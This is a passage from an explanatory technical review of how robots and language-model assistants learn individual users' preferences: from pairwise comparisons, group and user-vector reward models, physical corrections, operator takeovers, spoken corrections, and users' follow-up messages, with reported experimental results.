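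The volunteers then compared the predicted favourite with four random gaits, without being told that the learning phase was over. Four of them chose the favourite every time, one chose it three times and one chose it only once. That makes 20 of 24 choices, or 83%, but the method failed for one person. Preferred step lengths varied from 8.4 cm to 17.7 cm, nearly the whole range on offer, so a single factory setting would have suited few of the volunteers.

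*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton from 20 comparisons, fewer than the earlier method used. It drew most new candidates from close to settings that had already done well. Five healthy people, all familiar with the device, preferred the result to random settings 90.7% of the time. A session took about 21 minutes, including the final check. People chose the random setting more often when it resembled the optimised one, so the score depends on how different the alternatives are. The same caution applies to the 83%, so the two figures are hard to compare.

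It is also unclear how much the software adds. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 healthy people a remote control to adjust four settings of a hip exoskeleton themselves. The participants were satisfied after 10.9 minutes on average, and used 16.6% less energy than when the motors gave no help. This was a different device with fewer settings, but a remote control may be good enough for a few settings that people can feel.

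In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, a series of case studies, one prosthesis user completed a comparison-based search for a comfortable setting, then ranked the starting setting above the optimised one. This is a single case, but it exposes a gap in the other tests. Beating random settings does not show that the search improved on the starting setting, so a developer should include that setting in the final check.

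Apart from this case, the walkers in these studies were healthy or able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. People with paraplegia may also tire sooner, so the program would have fewer answers to learn from.

A robot may need fewer comparisons from a person if it reuses their answers in similar situations. An exoskeleton setting that feels right at one walking speed will probably feel about right at a slightly higher one. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) built this assumption into a Gaussian process by making the walking speed or the load one of its inputs. They tested it on recorded answers from nine healthy adults. With five trials in each condition, sharing answers across conditions raised the correlation between the estimated preferences and those from the full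 data from 0.64 to 0.72 for an ankle device and from 0.48 to 0.53 for an elbow device. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse. Nobody has yet shown that the method shortens a live session.

### Using other people's answers

A new user's preferences probably resemble someone else's, so data from earlier users can help. In University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, a neural network trained on earlier wearers' choices ranks candidate settings for an ankle exoskeleton, and the new wearer chooses between the top candidate and their own previous choice. Using other people's data does not guarantee a short session, though. Liu, Li and colleagues list 50 rounds for this system and 20 for their own, which used no such data.

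The simplest way to pool data is to fit one reward model to everyone, as in general training, but such a model cannot represent opposite tastes. A bigger or more capable model does not solve this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on individual users' preferences in three domains and found that the best, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any of them. In one model family, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter model in all three. Newer models may do better, but general ability cannot reveal a taste that the user has not yet shown.

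At the other extreme, the developer can fit a separate model for each user. Users with opposite tastes then cannot distort each other's models, but each model has to learn from one person's few answers. Two compromises are sorting users into a few groups and describing each user with a short list of numbers.

### Sorting users into groups

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, developed a grouping method called PREC. Each user watches a different set of short movement clips and labels each one good or bad, which takes less effort than comparing pairs. The developer decides how many groups there will be, and the method then works as follows:

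1. It ignores the labels at first and trains a network on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state will change at the next moment. This network, the *encoder*, learns to summarise movement without being misled by labelling mistakes. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. It adds a small reward model for each group on top of the encoder.
3. It calculates how probable each group's reward model makes a user's labels, and puts the user in the group with the best fit.
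4. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels. Everyone else's labels also count, but with a weight of only 0.05, so that a group with few members does not fit itself too closely to them.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps, eight times in these experiments, and then trains one policy for each group from recorded movements.

Assigning users to groups uses Bayes' rule again, with the groups as hypotheses. Suppose a user has labelled three clips. Group A's model gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.50, and group B's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.12. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs in A is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12), or about 0.81. Unlike the coffee robot's two hypotheses, the groups come from the data and change as users move between them. Kim and colleagues prove that no round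 of reassigning and retraining lowers the method's overall measure of fit, so the measure settles at some value. They do not prove that the resulting groups are the best possible.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users and four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Each user weighted three qualities, such as stability, regularity and energy use, differently, and called a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. They evaluated the groups using the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when people are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. With 50 labels per user and two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best competing method scored 0.62. With five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, even though the competing method was given the three qualities directly and PREC was not. The competing methods first estimated each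 user's preferences separately and then grouped the results, so errors in the individual estimates carried over into the groups.

Better groups also led to better policies. With three or five groups and accurate labels, PREC beat the single shared policies and the individual policies in all four environments, both on average satisfaction and among the least satisfied 30% of users. It mostly kept its lead when Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels.

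Much of the benefit seems to come from the encoder. On the hopper, average satisfaction was 0.77 with the full method, 0.75 without the small weight on other groups' labels, 0.64 without the encoder, and 0.68 without either. Other groups' labels therefore helped only when the encoder was used.

Groups lose their advantage over individual models once users provide enough data. On the hopper, PREC clearly beat individual models when each user gave between 10 and 50 labels. At 500 labels, individual models had the highest average satisfaction. A developer might still prefer a few groups because five policies are easier to test than five thousand, which matters for medical robots that need approval.

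The simulated users also differed only in how they weighed the same three qualities, whereas real owners may care about entirely different things. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots. They had to adapt several rival methods from other settings, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

### Describing a user with a few numbers

A user of the writing assistant may agree with one group about length and with another about tone. A *user vector*, a short list of numbers for each person, can represent such mixtures. *LoRe* (2025) first learns a set of basis rewards from many users' comparisons. For a new user it keeps these fixed and learns only how much weight each one deserves:

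r_u(x, y) = w₁b₁(x, y) + w₂b₂(x, y) + …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the basis rewards for answer y to request x, and w₁, w₂ and so on are user u's weights. Suppose there are three basis rewards, for brevity, plain wording and warmth. In practice, training produces them without labels, and they may not match any named quality. A short reply scores 2 higher than a long one on brevity, 1 higher on plain wording and 1 lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the short reply's reward is 1.4 higher, so she should choose it 80% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.5 lower, so he should choose it 38% of the time. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how training fits these weights to a user's choices in the same way as it fits an ordinary reward model.

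A few answers can be enough because they only have to determine a short vector for each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents a similar method, PReF, and reports that five answers from a new user were enough to beat a standard reward model. PReF then steers the language model's responses as they are generated, without changing the model's weights, so the developer can keep one model for everyone and store only the vector for each user.

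Another method, VPL, trains a second network to convert a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over the vector, so it represents uncertainty as the Bayesian cup robot does. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several of these methods by using each to select the best of 64 candidate texts. LoRe had eight basis rewards and PReF had sixteen. VPL was the strongest of the methods that build rewards from shared parts, but a ranking method that needed no labelled comparisons from the user matched it on all three datasets. Asking for comparisons may therefore add little when an assistant already has a record of what someone has written or chosen.

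User vectors did less well in the robot experiments. Kim and colleagues adapted VPL and a method that learns a vector for each user's identity, and both performed worse than PREC when labels were scarce. This does not necessarily contradict the result with five answers, because five answers are enough to infer a new user's preferences only if the system has already learned which differences between people matter. The robot experiments provided little data for learning this, with 30 simulated users and 50 or 100 labels each.

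A user vector also cannot represent a preference that the basis rewards leave out. If no earlier user needed replies that work well when read aloud by a screen reader, no combination of weights will produce them, however many questions the new user answers. The developer can detect this by checking whether the fitted vector predicts answers that were not used to fit it. If it does not, that user probably needs their own model, or at least a few weights of their own.

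### When new preferences erase the old task

When an existing reward model is adapted to one person, it can also fit the new preferences so closely that it loses the original task. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*. In *FLoRA*, they took a simulated robot that could already close a drawer and supplied 200 comparisons from a simulated user who wanted it to close the drawer from the right. After they retrained the whole reward model on these comparisons, it gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but it could end up pushing against the table instead of closing the drawer.

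The failure makes sense because the robot closed the drawer in both options, so the answers showed which side the user preferred but not that closing the drawer mattered. The writing assistant could fail in the same way. If its user compares only pairs of correct answers and always picks the shorter one, a reward model retrained on her choices may reward short answers even when they are wrong.

FLoRA, the remedy that Marta and colleagues propose, trains an adapter for the reward model instead of retraining the whole model. If W₀ is a table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

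W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables and only they change. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ holds 65,536 numbers. At the width of 16 that Marta and colleagues used, B and A together hold 8,192, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins with exactly the original rewards, and its limited size makes it harder for a few comparisons to rewrite them everywhere.

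FLoRA worked on real robots, although simulated users supplied the preferences. A four-legged robot that already followed people had to learn to stay on one side of them. Over 20 attempts with each method, it still followed the person 65% of the time with FLoRA and 10% of the time after full retraining. SURF, a rival method that adds altered and automatically labelled examples to the data, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided with something in 40% of attempts, against 10% with FLoRA. With so few attempts, the difference in near-collisions is more convincing than the difference in success, which amounts to two attempts.

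An adapter can also limit how well the robot learns the new preference. In the simulated drawer task with 200 comparisons, FLoRA preserved the original task better than full retraining did, but it satisfied the new preference less well. With 400 comparisons, it did better on both. A developer who still has the original comparisons can also mix them back into the training data, but the results were uneven. This prevented most of the damage to the original behaviour in a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, but in the drawer task it preserved the original behaviour less well than full retraining did.

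## Correcting a robot by taking over or speaking to it

Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The owner of the coffee robot can hold its arm away from the laptop, but when she lets go, the arm springs back to its planned path, so she has to keep pushing until the cup reaches the desk. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) built a robot that uses the push as evidence of what the person wants. It updates its estimate of the person's preferences while the arm is still moving, then replans the rest of the path.

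### What a push changes

The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of its features, as many comparison-based methods do. Here the sum is a cost, and the robot plans the path with the lowest one. After a push it goes through four steps:

1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The bent path is its estimate of what the person wanted.
2. It measures the features of both paths.
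3. It changes the weight of each feature according to the difference.
4. It replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

The third step uses this rule, in which α is the step size:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature of the robot's path - feature of the corrected path)

Suppose the robot planned to carry the cup at an average height of 0.5 m above the desk, and her push lowers the average to 0.2 m. With a step size of 2, the weight on height rises by 2 × (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.6. The robot now penalizes height more, so it plans a lower path. The weight doesn't set an exact height, so the new path may average 0.3 m and she pushes down again, or it may average 0.1 m and she pushes up, which reduces the weight.

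The rule changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two paths, whether or not she cared about it. If her push also lengthened the path from 1.0 m to 1.1 m, the weight on length falls by 0.2, and the robot becomes slightly more likely to take detours.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup, and the participants had to make the arm hold the cup upright, keep it close to the table or steer it around a laptop. They used less force and time with the learning robot than with an arm that sprang back, and the learning robot's paths came closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood what they wanted, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and the other arm 1.7. They did not find the learning robot's reactions any easier to anticipate.

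The researchers chose the "true" preference for each task and showed participants the path to aim for. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can convey a preference by pushing the robot, but it did not test whether the robot could learn what participants themselves liked. The robot also had only two features to consider in each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting.

A robot can also lose information by treating each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people often need several connected corrections to convey one wish. Suppose the owner lifts the arm over the laptop's screen and then presses it down on the far side. If the robot learns from one push at a time, the two pushes move the weight on height in opposite directions and may cancel out. Together they suggest that she wants the cup high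 near the screen and low elsewhere.

### When the right feature is missing

The method can learn the wrong preference when a person cares about something that the robot's cost function leaves out. Suppose the cost function includes height above the desk but not distance from people. The owner pushes the arm away from her body, and the arm dips by 3 cm as it moves. Height is the only feature in the cost function that has changed, so the method increases its weight. The robot then carries the next cup lower but just as close to her as before.

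Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed a remedy based on how efficient the push was. Someone who wanted a lower cup would push down, and a hard sideways push is a strange way to achieve a 3 cm dip. Their robot therefore compares the actual push, u, with u\*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2 × (|u|² - |u\*|²))

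Here k is the number of dimensions in the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a downward push of strength 2 would have been enough for the dip. If she pushed sideways with a strength of 10, β is 7 / (2 × 96), or about 0.04. If she pushed almost straight down with a strength of 2.5, β is 7 / (2 × 2.25), or about 1.6. A high β suggests that she meant to change the height, and a low β suggests that she had some other purpose.

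To turn β into a probability, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push. The robot then learns roughly in proportion to its confidence that a push concerned a known feature. It updates the weights fully when it is certain that the push did, and not at all when it is certain that the push did not.

In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected the robot in four tasks. In two of them, the robot's cost function lacked the feature that participants had to correct. The cautious robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour in these tasks than one that learned fully from every push, and participants reported less unwanted learning. In the other two tasks, the cost function included the feature, and the caution did no measurable harm.

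The remedy keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still has no feature for distance from people, so the owner will have to push the arm away again tomorrow. A push can also look efficient even when the robot has no feature for its purpose. If the owner presses the arm straight down because it blocks her view of a screen, her push is the same as that of someone who wants the cups lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They expect it to get worse as the list of features grows, because some combination of features will then fit almost any single push. Only many varied corrections would show that no combination fits them all. Their tests used only a few features, so it is unclear how often this would happen in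 a real home.

### When people take over

The owner lets the robot carry on for a while before she steps in, and when she does so is also evidence of her preferences. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald studied 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. They turned each takeover into two kinds of comparison.

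For the time after the takeover, the program compares the person's path with the one the robot had planned. It divides both paths into 30 matching points and counts the person's as better at every point. For the time before the takeover, the program assumes that things were getting worse, so it counts each moment as better than the next. If the person takes over after four seconds and the robot records its state every 0.1 seconds, the program gets about 40 comparisons from before the takeover and 30 from after. A neural network then learns to give each moment a value that fits these comparisons, much as a reward model does.

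Nobody can observe how much a person values a given moment, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two indirect tests. In the first, the program had to infer where the object should go, and its error was the KL divergence between its guess and the right answer (0 is a perfect guess). While choosing among designs, they measured an error of 0.07 with comparisons from after the takeover and 0.16 with comparisons from before it. Treating each correction as one comparison between two whole paths gave an error of 0.70, probably because this hides where the paths differ.

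The second test was to predict how many seconds remained until the person took over. The comparisons from before did better on this test, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. In the final experiments, a system with a separate network for each kind of comparison had the lowest error on the first test and the second lowest on the second. It did not differ significantly from the better single network on either test, so the benefit of combining them is that one system does well on both. The system did about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

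A robot that can predict a takeover could slow down or ask for help first. But the second test made prediction a little easier than it would be in real use, because the program was given the true goal, which a robot would have to guess. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not train a robot on the learned values, so nobody knows yet whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections.

The assumption that the value declines steadily is also often wrong. A robot may behave perfectly for three seconds and then swerve, in which case the assumption would produce about 30 false comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald tried a version in which the value rises to a peak and then falls, but it did worse on both tests.

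The moment of a takeover also depends on the person. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot appears more competent. An early takeover may therefore reflect high expectations rather than bad behaviour, much as trainers' standards rise as a robot improves. In the 2026 experiments, timing helped to infer the goal from the first movements of a correction. It added little when the precise goal was inferred from where the person let go, presumably because most of the information was already in that position.

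### Training large robot models on takeovers

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It has no short list of weighted features that a push could adjust. Developers usually start by training it to imitate demonstrations, which operators record by driving the robot remotely. A model trained this way makes small mistakes that put the robot in situations the demonstrations never covered, where it is likely to make bigger mistakes. Takeovers are useful because the operator demonstrates what to do in those situations.

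Most systems that train these models on takeovers learn from expert operators how to do a task well, rather than learning one user's preferences. An expert who guides a charger into a socket shows the robot something nearly every owner would want, whereas the coffee robot's owner has a preference about laptops that her neighbour may not share.

The best-known example is RECAP, the method in *π*0.6*, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025 and published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. It works as follows:

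1. **Value function.** People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1 and a failure adds a large penalty. A network learns from these totals to predict the return from any situation. On a successful attempt, this is simply minus the number of steps left.
2. **Advantage label.** The program checks whether each short run of movements brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, it labels the movements positive, and otherwise negative.
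3. **Conditioned policy.** The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that went with it in training.
4. **Deployment data.** The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert who takes over when it errs. The developers add these attempts to the data and retrain both networks, each time from the original pretrained versions, to keep them from drifting.

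Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer to the end, so the advantage is +20. If a shirt had slipped from its gripper and the new prediction were 320, the advantage would be -70.

A value function helps locate mistakes whose effects show up later. *π*0.6* gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it. A good value function drops at the grasp, where the robot made the mistake.

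RECAP always labels the expert's movements positive, whatever the value function predicts. Physical Intelligence admits that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task, so it relies on takeovers to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements.

On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding data from the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

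Only part of this improvement came from the takeovers. In an experiment on folding T-shirts, the robots learned without corrections, using only their own attempts and people's verdicts on them, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. RECAP learns much more slowly than an arm that adapts during a push, since each round of training takes about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics chip.

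RECAP's reward would give the coffee robot the wrong incentive, because the path over the laptop is quicker than the detour. The owner's takeovers would count as positive examples, but any detour the robot made on its own would tend to get a negative label for being slow.

The developer could fix this by letting her decide what counts as success, so that a delivery over the laptop counts as a failure. Physical Intelligence did something similar when it required folded T-shirts to have the collar centred and facing up. The attempts started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. The robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts each. A stricter definition of success can therefore change how a robot works, but few owners would judge 1,200 deliveries.

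### How far to trust the operator

RECAP trusts every movement an expert makes during a takeover. Two methods from 2026 are more selective.

In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) assume that people move more consistently in some directions than in others. An operator plugging in a charger might turn one joint by nearly the same amount each time, while the angle of another varies because it hardly matters. On that task, corrections varied about three times as much along the least consistent joint as along the most consistent one.

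BEE leaves the large model frozen and trains a small policy that adjusts its proposed movements. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much such corrections vary along each direction. The small policy may depart from the predicted correction to earn more reward, but only within a limit. For each direction, the departure counts as

(departure / spread of people's corrections)²

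If corrections to one joint have a spread of 1 degree, a departure of 3 degrees counts as 9, but it counts as only 1 if the spread is 3 degrees. The policy therefore stays close to the operator where people are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, which also uses takeovers but does not weigh them by direction. Both started from the same model and had the same amount of robot data, including about 20 recorded episodes of corrections. The intervention rate is the share of training time steps in which the operator was in control.

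| Task | Success before training | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Intervention rate with RLT | Intervention rate with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

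BEE had the highest success rate on every task and needed less help on all three real ones. Part of its lead comes from learning faster, since RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data. For the charger and the cloth, the success rates cover only the final, precise phase. On the cloth task, the operator was in control for almost two thirds of the training steps.

There is less evidence for weighing each direction separately than the table suggests, because Zhao and colleagues report testing the system without it on only two tasks. With a single limit for all directions instead, the system did just as well on the charger but much worse on the snack packet.

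Consistency is also a questionable measure of preference. If an operator made the same mistake every time, BEE would keep the policy close to that mistake. If several owners shared a robot and half of them always pushed the cup higher while the other half always pushed it lower, their corrections would vary widely in height. BEE would then treat height as unimportant, even though each owner cares a lot about it. Zhao and colleagues leave the case of multiple operators to future work.

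*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, deals with operators' clumsiness at the start of a takeover. The operator uses motion capture to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands while watching through a headset. Even skilled operators can't match the robot's pose exactly when they take over. They hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to get used to its position before they make any progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage.

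A policy trained to copy every takeover succeeded less often on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. *ROVE* instead applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the hesitation does not get credit for the success that follows.

*ROVE* also uses a deliberately optimistic value function. An ordinary value function predicts the average outcome from a situation, which is low if the data contain many failures and awkward recoveries. *ROVE* gives more weight to outcomes above the prediction. With a setting of 0.9, for example, an outcome above the prediction counts nine times as much as one equally far below it. This moves the prediction towards the best recoveries in the data, and the policy learns to favour movements that lead to them.

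Over three rounds, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at erasing a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 attempts at putting bread into a toaster. The position of the penalty seems to matter, but the evidence is weak. In one version of the whiteboard task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered the success rate from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts.

How much to trust a takeover probably depends on the controls and on who is using them. RECAP's robots had two arms with simple grippers, which are easier to take over smoothly than a humanoid's hands. An owner at home has no operator training, so her takeovers may start as awkwardly as those in *ROVE*, even on a simple arm.

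### What one sentence can repair

Speaking to a robot requires no skill with the controls. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examined what a sentence can achieve without retraining the robot's model. They first sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks. In about half of the instructions with failures, the robot misunderstood a description such as "the middle bowl" and took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row. In about a quarter, it picked the wrong object. In 5% to 7%, it completed the first part of a task and abandoned the second. In the remaining 22% to 23%, it had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force.

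Their method repairs only this last group. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a period of time, and the robot adds that movement to what its own model outputs. The robot's own model then finishes the task unaided. The robot can reuse the same sentence on later attempts.

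After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts at picking up and placing a familiar object, in each of two conditions. It succeeded in all 30 when it was given one sentence for each group of ten attempts that had gone badly. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, as Kwon and colleagues had predicted, because those failures involved planning.

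The simulated results are weaker. Correcting the robot with sentences turned 65 of 139 failed attempts at familiar tasks and 33 of 328 at unfamiliar ones into successes, but Kwon and colleagues did not check how many would have succeeded on a second try without a correction. When they applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, 5 of the 9 failures became successes and 8 of the 41 successes became failures. They also wrote all the sentences themselves, and an ordinary user may be worse at judging sizes and times.

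The limit comes partly from the format, which only lets a sentence shift a movement. Saying "the other bowl" therefore has no effect, however clearly the user says it. The robot also learns nothing from the correction. It replays the same shift, and the user has to give a new sentence for each new task.

In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes over to correct the robot and gives a reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses the correction and the reason to write a small program with a condition and a cost. In this example, the condition is that the mug is close to the plate, and the cost rises as the mug tilts. The system checks the program against all the corrections of that type and revises it if it does not fit them.

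In use, the frozen robot model proposes several movements. When the condition holds and the score is high enough, the system predicts where each movement would take the objects and picks the one with the lowest score. The threshold is the lowest score recorded just before any takeover, so the system would have reacted to every one of them. One needlessly early takeover could therefore make the robot overcautious.

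With five to eight corrections per task, the method raised progress on real-world tasks from 35.1% to 61.0%. The corrections also carried over to new objects, positions and scenes without further training. The method requires far less from the user than RECAP, which needs hundreds of attempts, but the tasks differ too much to compare the results directly.

A spoken reason can also identify a feature that a push alone cannot. If the coffee robot's owner pushes the arm away and says "not so close to me", the system can write a cost based on distance from her body, even if no developer included one. But these costs depend on the positions and shapes of objects. "Go around the laptop when the cup is full" can be written as a condition and a cost, but the robot would still need a way to tell how full the cup is.

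## Training an assistant on its own conversations

A language model can act on a user's remark directly, whereas a robot needs extra software to turn "not so close to me" into a different movement. When the writing assistant's user says "shorter, please", the next draft is usually shorter. But the model's weights have not changed, so tomorrow's first draft will have five paragraphs again. To make the change last, the developer can store the user's preference in memory, train an adapter for that user or update the model that everyone shares.

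### Where to keep what the assistant learns

| | Memory | Adapter for one user | Update to the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can learn | Facts and preferences that someone has put into words | Habits of tone, length and layout that are hard to describe | Better answers for everyone, such as fewer errors |
| Cost | Little to set up, but the notes take up space in every request | A training run and a set of stored weights for each user | One large training run, then tests of the whole model |
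| How to undo it | Delete the note | Switch off the adapter | Go back to an earlier version, which also removes everything learned since |
| Who suffers from a mistake | One user | One user | Every user |

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of these options with real people. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Another was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt, a simple form of memory. The other two were copies of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and one of these also had a short learned code for each person, similar to a user vector.

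After seeing one answer from each model, people picked the model with the personal code 31.8% of the time, the model trained only on pooled ratings 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above the unmodified one on a 100-point scale. The personal code added another 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general liked.

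The poor result for memory may not apply to the best current assistants. The Llama models were small, Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts, and the models with descriptions wrote shorter answers, which explained much of their low score. The small benefit of the personal code is harder to dismiss, because the people who had supplied the ratings also judged the result. The code took up the space of only ten tokens (words or parts of words), while the descriptions averaged 175 or 581, depending on the version.

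### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

The people in that experiment had rated answers on purpose, which few users do in daily life. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on ordinary follow-up messages, without ratings, comparisons or a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model often gives a better answer once it has read the user's complaint. It trains the model to give that better answer before the complaint arrives:

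1. Take the conversation so far (x), the assistant's answer (y) and the user's follow-up message (o).
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer when it sees only the conversation so far.
3. Put the follow-up message into the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model does not write a new answer.
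4. Subtract the logarithm of the old probability from the logarithm of the new one. The difference is the token's advantage.
5. Change the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, when the follow-up message is absent.

In symbols, the fourth step is

advantage of token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) - log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

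Suppose a user asks for a reply to a client, the draft begins with "Certainly!", and she writes back "just the email, please". Once her message is in the model's context, the probability of "Certainly" falls from 0.30 to 0.03, so its advantage is log(0.03 / 0.30), or about -2.3. A later word whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 has an advantage of about +0.7. Training makes the assistant less likely to open with "Certainly" the next time someone asks for an email, and barely changes the parts of the draft that her message did not affect.

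This is called *self-distillation*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the same model with the follow-up message in its prompt. On average, the update is equivalent to a step that reduces the KL divergence between the model without the message and the model with it.

A single reward for the whole draft would lose most of this detail. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one answer criticized as redundant but correct and another as compact but full of typos, which might both get a score of 0.8. The paper's method trains a model to produce answers that match given feedback, then asks it for an answer that matches praise, much as RECAP asks a robot for movements with a positive label.

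This advantage measures how much the model's probability for a token has changed, not how much better than average the token is. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two are closely related under strong assumptions. The user must choose messages with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward they bring her, and the model must revise its answers according to Bayes' rule. The average log-ratio for a whole answer then equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. Real users and models fit these assumptions only loosely. In practice the model evaluates its own answers, so if it misunderstands a message, it learns the wrong lesson, and the method has no way to correct the error.

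Irrelevant follow-up messages seem to do little harm. In one example, a user who had received a friendly email draft asked for 27 × 4, and the advantages for the words in the draft were all close to zero. When the user instead asked for a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages.

### What the model learned from 14,000 conversations

For general training, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of the WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 14,000 of its conversations had at least one follow-up message, and these provided about 50,000 examples. Older GPT models had written the answers, so the data was off-policy.

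The table shows scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a model judges the answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
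| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
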